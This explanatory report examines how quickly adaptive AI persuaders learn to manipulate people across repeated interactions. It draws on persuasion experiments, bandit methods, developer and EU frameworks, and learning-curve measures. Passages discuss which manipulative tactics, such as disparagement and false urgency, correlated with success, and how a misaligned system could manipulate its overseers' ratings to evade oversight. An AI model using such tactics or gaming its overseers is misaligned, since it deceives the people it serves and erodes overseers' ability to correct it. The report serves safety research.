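# Measuring how quickly AI systems learn to manipulate people across repeated interactions

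## What it means for an AI system to learn to manipulate

AI systems that converse with people can change what those people believe and do. Researchers mostly measure this with systems that stay the same throughout a study. Each participant talks to the system once, and the researchers record how far that person's view moved. Once a system is in use, though, its operator can log which messages led to a sale, a donation or a good rating, and adjust the system before its next conversation. Few people have studied how fast a system improves in this way, which is different from how persuasive it is on a given day. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri et al., 2025), a survey of more than 150 works on computational persuasion, lists the design of adaptive persuasion systems among the field's open challenges.

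### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is any attempt to use communication to change what a person believes or does, and that person is the *target*. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one Bozdag and colleagues borrow from the communication scholar O'Keefe, which counts only successful and intentional efforts to influence someone who keeps their freedom of choice. That definition is hard to apply in a study of learning because systems also learn from failed attempts, and it is unclear whether a program that picks messages by their past results intends anything. It is easier to count every attempt as persuasion and measure success separately as the *persuasive effect*, which is the average change in targets' beliefs or actions compared with a control group.

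*Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for example through deception or by exploiting a weakness. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes as offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The paper acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body.

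Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ties it to the target not fully noticing or understanding the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone. The teenager hides nothing, but most people would still call the nagging manipulative. The entry sorts existing accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. The trickery account covers guilt trips but not plain peer pressure, which requires no false belief. Some philosophers accept that manipulation is either trickery or pressure and leave open what the two have in common. Two laboratories could therefore read the same transcript and disagree about whether it contains manipulation, so anyone who reports that a system learned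 to manipulate has to say which tactics they counted.

There is also a difference between what a manipulator does and what comes of it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate *process harm* from *outcome harm*. Process harm is the wrong of going around someone's judgement, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm requires that the attempt succeed and that the resulting belief or action be bad for the target. (Honest persuasion can end badly too: a person with good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal may not know about the child's allergy.)

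Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They separately measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy, because legitimate arguments in the same conversation may have caused some of the change.

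An AI system usually learns from an outcome, such as a donation, a changed answer or a thumbs-up, which doesn't show how the system achieved it. A system can become more persuasive by finding better evidence or by finding better ways to bypass people's judgement, and donations rise in both cases. To measure how fast a system learns to *manipulate*, a researcher has to track both how persuasive its messages are and how often they use manipulative tactics.

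### The closed loop

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot that greets each visitor to its website with one of four opening lines, all of them true, written by the staff. After each visit, the software updates the average donation for the line it used, counting visitors who gave nothing, and makes the lines with higher averages more likely to appear. After a few thousand visitors, most people see the line that has raised the most money, and nobody at the charity needs to understand why it works.

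A *closed loop* is a repeated cycle of attempt, measured result and adjustment. An *adaptive persuader* is a system in such a loop that changes its behaviour toward later targets because of results with earlier ones. A *fixed persuader* does not change between targets.

*Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment close to the charity example. A program used people's survey answers to decide which charity to show them, then recorded how they felt about a hypothetical donation to it, which stood in for a real gift. The program learned to show Greenpeace to many participants and more polarising charities to particular groups, such as the National Rifle Association to people who felt strongly about the right to bear arms. The gains from this targeting were modest. Showing liberals Planned Parenthood instead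 of Greenpeace raised their average response by 7.2%.

The harder problem was deciding when to stop experimenting. An algorithm that settles early on the message doing best so far may abandon a better one after a few unlucky results, while one that keeps experimenting sends weak messages to many people. In simulations built on pilot data, Athey and colleagues found that standard algorithms dropped options too quickly to learn the best rule, so they made theirs keep testing every option for longer.

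Language models can sit in the same kind of loop. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *MA²P*, built a persuader that keeps a running count of what has worked. Before each conversation it looks up the subject area $d$, such as health or finance, and chooses the broad strategy $m$ with the most recorded successes there:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; n(m, d)$$

The strategies come from a well-known list of influence principles, including appeals to authority and to what other people do. Several modules infer the target's beliefs and wishes and write the messages. An evaluator then decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the count $n(m, d)$ goes up by one, and the next conversation in that area starts from the new value.

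With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the success rate was 79%, compared with 45% for the same model on its own. Four other models gained between 20 and 29 points. A language model played each person (a *simulated target*) and also judged success. Because the comparison is between the whole system and the model alone, it does not show how much the counting contributed or how performance changed from the first conversation to the last. The rule also looks crude, because failures don't change the count. If all counts start at zero, a strategy with one early success stays on top even if it fails nine times out of ten afterwards.

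If one of the four lines in the charity example falsely said that a donor would double every gift made before midnight, and that line raised the most, the software would keep it, even though nobody at the charity had decided to deceive visitors on a large scale. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines this kind of manipulation, which arises without the designers' intent. It defines a system as having an *incentive* to manipulate if doing so would increase its reward during training. A system with this incentive may never learn to manipulate if it has too little data or training. Measuring learning speed means, in effect, measuring how much of each the system needs before it starts to manipulate.

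### Where the learning happens

There are four places where an AI system can use what it learns about people, and they differ in how long the resulting change lasts and which people it affects.

The shortest-lived adaptation happens within a single conversation. If the target objects to the cost, for example, the system's next message addresses cost. El-Sayed and colleagues give this real-time adjustment as one reason conversational AI carries new risks of manipulation. The adjustment normally ends with the conversation, so a system that doesn't change between conversations can be very responsive within each one and still start its ten-thousandth exactly as it started its first.

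Learning can also carry over between conversations with one person. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how assistants use long-term memory, describes the basic mechanism. The assistant stores short statements about the user, such as preferences and past facts, and software inserts them before the user's next question. The model doesn't change, only the text it reads. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory built specifically for persuasion, over simulated relationships that last years. It stores a record of past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, the concessions they tend to make, and which strategies have worked on them before. Unlike a plain list of facts about the user, the record of strategies links earlier attempts to their results.

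A third way for a system to learn is to carry information from one person to the next in notes or prompts. The success counts of Zhang and colleagues are one example, and written lessons are another. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a general design for AI agents, a second program examines a failed task and stores the cause as a short lesson, which the agent reads before attempting a similar task. A fundraising system could likewise store the note "visitors who mention money worries leave when asked for a monthly gift" and apply it to new visitors. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which covers agents that write software, argues that a stored record counts only when it changes later behaviour, and that only a test of the updated agent can show whether the change was an improvement.

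Retraining also applies what a system learned from some people to others, and it changes the model itself. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that ended in a donation. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Asking a real person to react to every output is slow, so developers often train a *reward model* on past results to predict how well a new message will do. The reward model can score far more messages than people could, but a persuader trained on those scores also learns the reward model's errors.

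A reward model can also make replies more persuasive without changing the persuader's weights. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a method in which a fine-tuned model drafts several replies and a second model picks the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which training on whether users were convinced made models more persuasive. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that such additional training made small open models as persuasive as the most advanced ones.

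An outside auditor can open a system's file of lessons and read that the system has started to recommend false deadlines. Weights can't be read this way, so after retraining the auditor has to infer the change from the system's behaviour.

### Exposure, personalisation and learning from results

A system can look more persuasive over time because of *repeated exposure*, *personalisation* or *learning from results*, and only the last is learning in the sense that matters here. The charity's chatbot, for example, might write to the same woman every week until she gives in the fifth. The chatbot may not have changed at all, and she may have given because she had heard from it five times, which is repeated exposure. If it finds in her profile that she owns a dog and opens with the charity's animal shelter, that is personalisation. It learns from results if, after writing to five hundred dog owners,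 it finds in the donation records that the shelter line raises less than the plain one and stops using it.

Repeated exposure can make a person easier or harder to influence. Gausen describes influence as cumulative and able to grow with repeated contact. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) draws on older psychology for the opposite tendency, in which repeated pressure makes people more resistant and an argument stops persuading them once they have heard it too often. The paper builds this resistance into its simulated targets as a rule, so its simulations cannot show how strong the effect is in real people. Because exposure alone can change how a person responds, a change in one person's response over several weeks is weak evidence about the system.

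Personalisation requires facts about the target, but a system can get these without observing whether its attempts at persuasion work. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, distinguishes between facts a system gathers from earlier chats and facts users enter themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies find that such facts improve persuasion by about three percentage points, while others find little or no gain. Even a large gain would not amount to learning. If a chatbot mentions dogs to every dog owner and would continue however badly this worked, it is using information about them but not learning from the results.

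A system can learn to use both personalisation and repeated exposure. The program of Athey and colleagues learned how to personalise by working out from earlier participants' responses which facts about a person were worth acting on. A learning system could likewise discover that a third message helps and a sixth drives people away. The clearest sign of learning is improvement on *held-out targets*, people or simulated people whom the system has not learned from. These strangers have had no earlier exposure, and if the system has the same kind of facts about them at the start and at the end, personalisation alone cannot explain the gain. A memory like the one in *MERIT* follows one person for years, so better results in the third year could come from familiarity, from knowing more facts about the person or from having learned what works, and a test on strangers cannot separate these explanations.

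### Why the speed matters

A closed loop lets someone who wants to misuse AI learn from failed attempts at almost no expense. Suppose a fraudster's opening message works on one person in a thousand. A test on a few hundred volunteers would probably find the message harmless. But if the fraudster sends twenty versions of it to a total of a hundred thousand people, about a hundred will fall for it, and the fraudster can see which versions worked and use them to write the next twenty. The fraudster's abilities next month depend less on the first message than on how many people they must target to make each improvement.

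Such loops may well run slowly in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. It notes that getting a message to people often costs more than writing it, and that people are harder to persuade when they have something to lose by being wrong. Both would also slow learning, because the system would have fewer attempts and fewer successes to learn from. Finding out how much would require studying a system as it learns, rather than a fixed persuader.

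The other concern is a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers intend. Its most important targets may be its *overseers*, the people or models whose judgement decides how developers train, correct or deploy it. Developers normally build the feedback loop themselves to make the system useful. The system answers, overseers rate the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Ratings are often *gameable feedback*, signals that a system can raise without serving the person who gives them. Carroll and colleagues list approval, clicks and watch time among the signals that a system could game through manipulation, and add that optimising over longer horizons gives it more opportunities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current training on human feedback may already reward models for manipulating users. It also warns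 that manipulation could help an AI system evade oversight, though experts disagree widely about how likely a serious loss of control is.

Overseers rate an AI system's work round after round as part of their job, so a system that manipulates them doesn't have to seek out targets as a fraudster does. The faster it learns what they will believe, the fewer rounds they have to notice that their ratings are diverging from the real quality of the work. If it learns quickly, they may have only a few, and the ratings they would normally consult are no longer reliable.

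## What tests of a single conversation measure

Most experiments on AI persuasion test a persuader that does not change during the experiment. Researchers ask people their view on a subject, randomly assign them to talk with the persuader or to a control group, and then ask their view again. Two large studies from 2026 show how much this design can establish. One also tested whether human persuaders improved after seeing their own results, which researchers have rarely measured.

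### AI against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 targets. In the first three, each target rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

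The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found this to be the most effective strategy.

The researchers recruited 132 ordinary crowd workers as a baseline, then sought stronger human opponents. They ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers competed to persuade people, and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

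| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among targets who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

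Much of the advantage seems to come from how fast AI writes. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. By the second experiment the debaters had received coaching, and the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly human length and speed. The unrestricted AI led the debaters by 4.1 points, while the restricted AI's lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

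Hackenburg and colleagues think the underlying cause is the number of factual claims. The restriction cut these from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked the persuasive effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase, and still tied with an AI that made about 12.

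False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Targets were also poor at noticing them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the target's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An adaptive persuader that learned only from changes in targets' attitudes would therefore get almost no signal to stop making false claims.

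The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus targets gave to Save the Children after a conversation. They talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, although the AI also persuaded more people to give something.

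In September 2026 the researchers contacted the targets again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the conversation. Because the study tested only one conversation, it can't show what would happen if the same people talked with the AI every week.

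### What the debaters learned from feedback

In the first experiment, each debater held about five practice conversations and about twenty real ones without learning how much they had changed anyone's attitude. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, each marked with the change in the target's attitude, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Then they argued the same issues again with the same incentives.

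The tool gave the debaters a record of past attempts with a measured result for each, which is much of what an adaptive persuader has. It also gave them examples from a stronger player. Their messages grew by about ten words, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The experiment rules out a dramatic improvement, but they may still have made a useful one, since a gain of 2.5 points would add about 30% to their original 8.3.

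The AI's lead over the debaters narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, which is more than the debaters gained. The rest of the narrowing is probably because the AI did slightly worse in the second experiment. (The 6.0 compares the AI with the debaters within the first experiment, while the 4.6 in the table pools the AI's results from three experiments.)

Few other results come as close to measuring how fast people learn to persuade from feedback, but the measurement is rough, with one score before a single round of feedback and one after. The experiment had no group of returning debaters who went without the tool, so the gain can't be attributed to feedback alone; it also includes the effects of extra practice and copying the AI. Practice and copying would normally help, so such a small gain is more surprising.

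One possible reason is that the debaters could not act on the lesson. If the lesson was to make many more claims, they still had to type them, unlike an AI, and their average response time rose from 95 to 110 seconds.

Twenty results also contain very little information. Suppose that the change in a single target's rating has a standard deviation of 20 points, so individual results are often 20 points above or below the average. A debater uses statistics in ten conversations and personal stories in ten others, then compares the averages. The standard error of that difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 9 points. A real 2-point advantage for one tactic would be too small to detect reliably. With 3,000 conversations for each tactic, the standard error falls to about half a point, and the same advantage becomes easy to detect. The AI systems held 6,489 unrestricted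 conversations in the first two experiments, and a developer could pool results like these to improve a single system. The debaters' slow progress is therefore weak evidence that a machine would also learn slowly.

The tournament suggests that selection may work better than coaching. Its winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than ordinary crowd workers, although the only feedback they had received was whether they had advanced. Better pay and practice may explain part of the difference. A program can also improve through selection, by trying many scripts and keeping the best.

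The AI never received feedback on its persuasiveness. Only the restricted version changed between targets in response to measured results, and what changed was the length of its messages. The models kept drifting from the length they had been told to aim for, so each day the researchers set a new target length:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters averaged 50 words and the model averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, the target for the second half would be 40. This is a small closed loop that revises the AI's instructions based on word count. If the researchers had revised them based on changes in attitude, they would have been testing an adaptive persuader.

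The researchers published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy. One reason they give is that transcripts labelled with persuasion results could help train persuasive models. Several of the researchers had built a reward model for persuasion in a 2025 study.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind recorded manipulative tactics separately from the effects of those tactics. Their studies of Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, personal finance and health.

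About a third of the 10,101 participants read cards that argued for one side. Another third talked with an AI that researchers had given a hidden goal and told to use particular manipulative tactics. The rest talked with an AI that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent false information.

The researchers recorded whether people strengthened their original view or switched sides, and then whether they would act on their view. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies they could invest a bonus, and in the health studies they could spend one on a trial of a food supplement. The groups, investment funds and supplements were all invented, which the researchers explained at the end. Using invented options protected participants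 from real harm, but it meant that nobody was deciding about their own savings or an illness.

The results differed by subject. On policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs and raised willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. In finance, both versions again had more effect than the cards on beliefs and willingness to invest, and the instruction helped only to strengthen views people already held. The health results were weaker and mixed. The AI told to manipulate was the best at getting people to switch supplements, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing. They also suspect that safety training made the model dull on medical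 subjects, and participants rated it as more repetitive on health.

A second language model checked every AI reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the AI without those instructions. Replies from the instructed AI were therefore more than three times as likely to contain a manipulative tactic, but the AI was not clearly more persuasive on policy.

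The results for individual tactics hint at why. The AI tended to be less successful in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful where it disparaged other groups of people or made the participant doubt their surroundings and sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Causation may also run the other way, since the AI may have turned to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

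If the correlations do reflect what works, an adaptive persuader would use fear less and disparagement more, while a fixed persuader told to use fear would keep using it even if it worked badly. The adaptive persuader could become more persuasive even as its overall rate of manipulative replies fell. The rate that a laboratory measures before release could therefore be a poor guide to the tactics the same model would use after a few thousand conversations with feedback.

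A system may also learn different tactics in different countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States. A system that had learned its best tactics with British participants might have to start over in India, or it might keep using tactics that work badly there. The study can't show which would happen, because the model did not learn from its results in any of the countries.

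### What developers and regulators test for

Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and a representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a formal threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and if the likely result is additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

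Google DeepMind (2026) presented the threshold and the study by Akbulut and colleagues together, as parts of the same effort to prevent misuse. According to the study, its methods were also the basis for the manipulation results that Google published when it released Gemini 3 Pro. At least some of Google's evidence on manipulation therefore comes from single conversations with a model that doesn't change.

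Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its earlier judgement of the risk. But a customer could build a system that keeps a file of successful tactics and improves every week without any change to the model, and this would not count as a new version. Google says its evaluations should allow for the systems that people are likely to build around a model. A test with such a file would fit that aim, but the framework doesn't require one.

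The framework recommends only moderately strict security against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, partly because Google expects the harm to develop relatively slowly, giving society time to defend itself. That may be right, but it depends in part on how fast someone with a stolen model could improve it using feedback from targets, which a test of one conversation doesn't measure.

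In 2023 OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks that it tracked, each rated on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. The framework now covers only severe harm, meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company said it would address the risk through its usage rules, which prohibit political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

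In May 2026 OpenAI returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. The company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

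This argument has some merit when applied to learning, because a test before release can't detect a loop that a customer hasn't built yet. But monitoring would reveal the learning only if someone compared a system's results over time, and OpenAI would often lack those results. For example, a fundraiser who uses its models knows which conversations led to donations, but OpenAI sees only the text.

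In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Applied to persuasion, this would mean treating the score from a single conversation as an adaptive persuader's starting point.

Providers of the most advanced AI models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Manipulation is one of four risks named in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess these four. The definition of manipulation covers distorting beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially in "multi-turn interactions" (conversations with several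 exchanges) or in ways people can't reasonably detect. Possible targets include large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

For each of the four risks, the chapter requires providers to set measurable risk levels defined by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's published framework sets such levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which seems inconsistent with this requirement.

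The chapter lists the ability to manipulate and the ability to learn new tasks adaptively as separate sources of risk. Its measures on evaluation, risk levels and monitoring do not include a specific test that combines the two. However, they require evaluations to be at least "state-of-the-art", so a provider might have to measure learning across targets if such tests became established. Monitoring could also fill part of the gap. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the EU's AI Office and companies discussed how data on real use could complement pre-release tests.

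Article 5 of the AI Act does not require anyone to run a test. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, the article bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A system that learns could gradually come to violate this ban. An AI sales assistant might start with honest product descriptions and learn, after several thousand customers, that people with gambling debts respond best to a last-minute offer. Its operator would then have a legal problem that did not exist at launch, and might not know about it without checks during use.

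### Why one score cannot give a learning rate

A learning curve plots a system's persuasive effect against the number of people it has already tried to persuade. A test of a fixed persuader measures one point on that curve. Suppose two fundraising systems each start out raising 10 pence more per person than a control conversation. The first retains nothing between conversations, and its effect is still 10 pence after ten thousand of them. The second revises its script after every hundred conversations, and its effect reaches 20 pence by the two-thousandth. In a test on the first day, they would score the same. If the second system had started at 8 pence, it would have scored lower than the first.

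Testing each new model does not solve this. If this year's model scores higher than last year's, the gain reflects everything its developer changed in between, such as more computing power or better training data. The gain could be large even if neither model learned anything from the people it tried to persuade.

A fixed persuader's score can also reflect someone else's learning. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their AI systems the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. For the donation experiment, they chose the model that had been the most persuasive in their previous studies and told it to use a kind of argument that had already proved effective at getting people to act. In effect, researchers had carried out the closed loop by hand over several studies. The AI's 14.7 pence advantage over the canvassers includes any gain from that process. The experiment can't show how large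 that gain was, because no target talked with the same model using an untested strategy.

To measure a learning rate, a researcher has to test the same system at least twice on held-out targets, with a known amount of feedback in between. Hackenburg and colleagues did roughly this with the debaters, but not with the AI.

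## How learning speed can be expressed in numbers

Testing a system twice shows how much it improved at manipulating people between the tests, but not whether most of the improvement came early or late, whether it will continue, or how many people the system had to practise on. Researchers can measure each of these, but a system that ranks above another on one measure can rank below it on a different one.

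### Seven measures of one learning curve

Take an invented example. A fixed persuader moves every target by 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. An adaptive persuader starts with a worse script and improves it as results come in. Once it has learned from $n$ targets, it moves the next one by an average of

$$E(n) = 10 - 5e^{-n/400}$$

points. Its first target moves by 5 points, and later ones by closer and closer to 10. (No real curve would be this smooth.)

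| Measure | Fixed persuader | Adaptive persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting effect | 9 points | 5 points |
| Ceiling | 9 points | 10 points |
| Slope at the start | 0 | 1.25 points per 100 targets |
| Time to a threshold of 9 points | 0 targets | about 644 targets |
| Average effect over the first 1,000 targets | 9 points | 8.2 points |
| Average effect over the first 5,000 targets | 9 points | 9.6 points |
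| Regret after 5,000 targets | 5,000 points | about 2,000 points |
| Gain on held-out targets after 2,000 targets | 0 | 5.0 points |

The *starting effect* is how persuasive a system is before it receives any feedback. It can be a very poor forecast of how persuasive the system will become. In a test on the first 100 targets, the adaptive persuader would average 5.6 points and rank far below the fixed one, although it will be the stronger persuader after about 644 targets.

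The *ceiling* is the level that the curve approaches, and describes how persuasive the system could eventually become. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they fit a curve to their data and extend it. But a flat stretch in the data may only mean that the system hasn't yet found a more effective tactic.

The *slope* is the gain per additional target, or how fast the system is improving at a given point on the curve. It changes along the curve. The adaptive persuader gains 1.25 points per 100 targets at the start but only 0.1 points per 100 after the first thousand. Weak persuaders have more room to improve, so a steep slope can belong to a system that isn't yet a concern.

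*Time to threshold* is the number of targets a system needs before its effect reaches a stated level. It is probably the easiest measure to act on, especially if the threshold is meaningful, such as the 8.3 points that elite debaters achieved in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. The adaptive persuader reaches 8 points after about 370 targets and 9.9 points after about 1,570. A system that starts at 8.9 points could also cross a 9-point threshold almost at once while learning almost nothing.

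The *area under the learning curve* is the sum of a system's effects on every target so far, so it measures the system's total influence. Dividing it by the number of targets gives the average effect. Because the adaptive persuader starts slowly, its total stays below the fixed persuader's until about 1,990 targets, roughly three times as many as it takes to become the better persuader. Anyone reporting an area has to justify where they stopped counting, because stopping at 1,000 targets favours the fixed persuader and stopping at 5,000 favours the adaptive one.

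*Regret* is the total effect lost while learning, compared with using the best strategy from the start. If the best strategy moves everyone by 10 points, the adaptive persuader's regret levels off at about 2,000 points, while the fixed persuader's keeps growing by one point with every target. Outside an invented example, nobody knows the best possible strategy, so researchers usually compare a system with the best option it had available. A system with only weak options can therefore have very low regret. Regret also counts the persuader's losses, so high regret is good for the people being manipulated.

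A researcher can measure the *gain on held-out targets* by saving copies of the system before and after learning, switching off further learning, and testing both copies on strangers. If a system meets each person only once, its ordinary results already come from strangers, but they include weak messages it sent only as experiments, and public opinion may have shifted while it was learning. Testing both frozen copies at the same time avoids both problems. The strangers may still be too similar to the people the system learned from to show whether the gain carries over to other groups.

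All seven measures can also describe manipulation itself if they use the share of messages that contain manipulative tactics instead of the persuasive effect. The time to threshold would then be, for example, the number of targets a sales assistant talks to before it uses a false deadline in one conversation out of ten.

Measuring learning speed by the number of targets leaves out how long the learning takes. A chatbot that holds 10,000 conversations a day would get through 2,000 targets in under five hours, while a canvasser would need months. But reaching targets quickly speeds up learning only if the results also arrive quickly. If the outcome is whether a donor is still giving after a year, a chatbot has to wait a year for its first result, however many conversations it holds.

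### How noise limits speed

A system can learn only as fast as it can distinguish good messages from bad ones, and people's answers vary for many reasons unrelated to the message. Suppose one message truly moves people by 6 points and another by 9. The standard formula for the number of people that a researcher needs per message is

$$m = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the messages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. The number 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5% (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). With a standard deviation of 25 points, the researcher needs about 1,090 people per message.

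People's starting views predict much of what they say afterwards. If adjusting for those views cuts the standard deviation to 15, about 390 people per message are enough. Many commercial systems can't make this adjustment because they record a donation or purchase but not what the person thought beforehand.

The formula squares the difference between the messages, so halving that difference from 3 points to 1.5 quadruples the number of people needed. This is one reason to expect learning curves to flatten. Early on, a system can find large improvements with few people, but the remaining improvements are smaller and each takes far more people to detect.

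Noise also inflates the measured score of the best-performing message. If twenty equally good messages are each tried on 100 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the message with the highest average will typically look about 4.7 points better than it really is, purely by chance. A company that reported this difference as learning would be wrong, and a test on new people would reveal the error.

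Like the system, a researcher who draws the learning curve has to tell real effects from noise. If each batch plotted on the curve compares 100 targets with a control group of 100 people, the standard error is about 3.5 points. A system stuck at 6 points would then appear to reach 9 in about a fifth of batches. Over ten batches, it would very probably appear to cross a 9-point threshold at least once without having learned anything.

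### Choosing while still learning

A persuader can act on less certainty than a researcher needs. With a standard deviation of 15, the better of the two messages will be ahead 92% of the time after each has been tried on 100 people, so the system could reasonably start to favour whichever is ahead at that point.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes the basic form, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, sees an uncertain reward for that option only, and tries to do well in the long run. The agent has to balance *exploration* (trying options it is unsure about) against *exploitation* (using the one that looks best so far), as Athey and colleagues did in their charity experiment.

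The simplest approach is to explore for a while and then commit. Suppose the system has 2,000 targets, tries each of the two messages on an equal number of people, and then sends everyone else the one that did better. If it tries each message on 20 people, only 20 get the weaker message during the trial, but it picks the wrong message about a quarter of the time, and its expected regret is about 1,610 points. If it uses the researcher's 390 people per message, it almost never picks wrongly, but it has already sent the weaker message to 390 people, and its expected regret is about 1,180. Expected regret is lowest, at about 660, with around 150 people per message.

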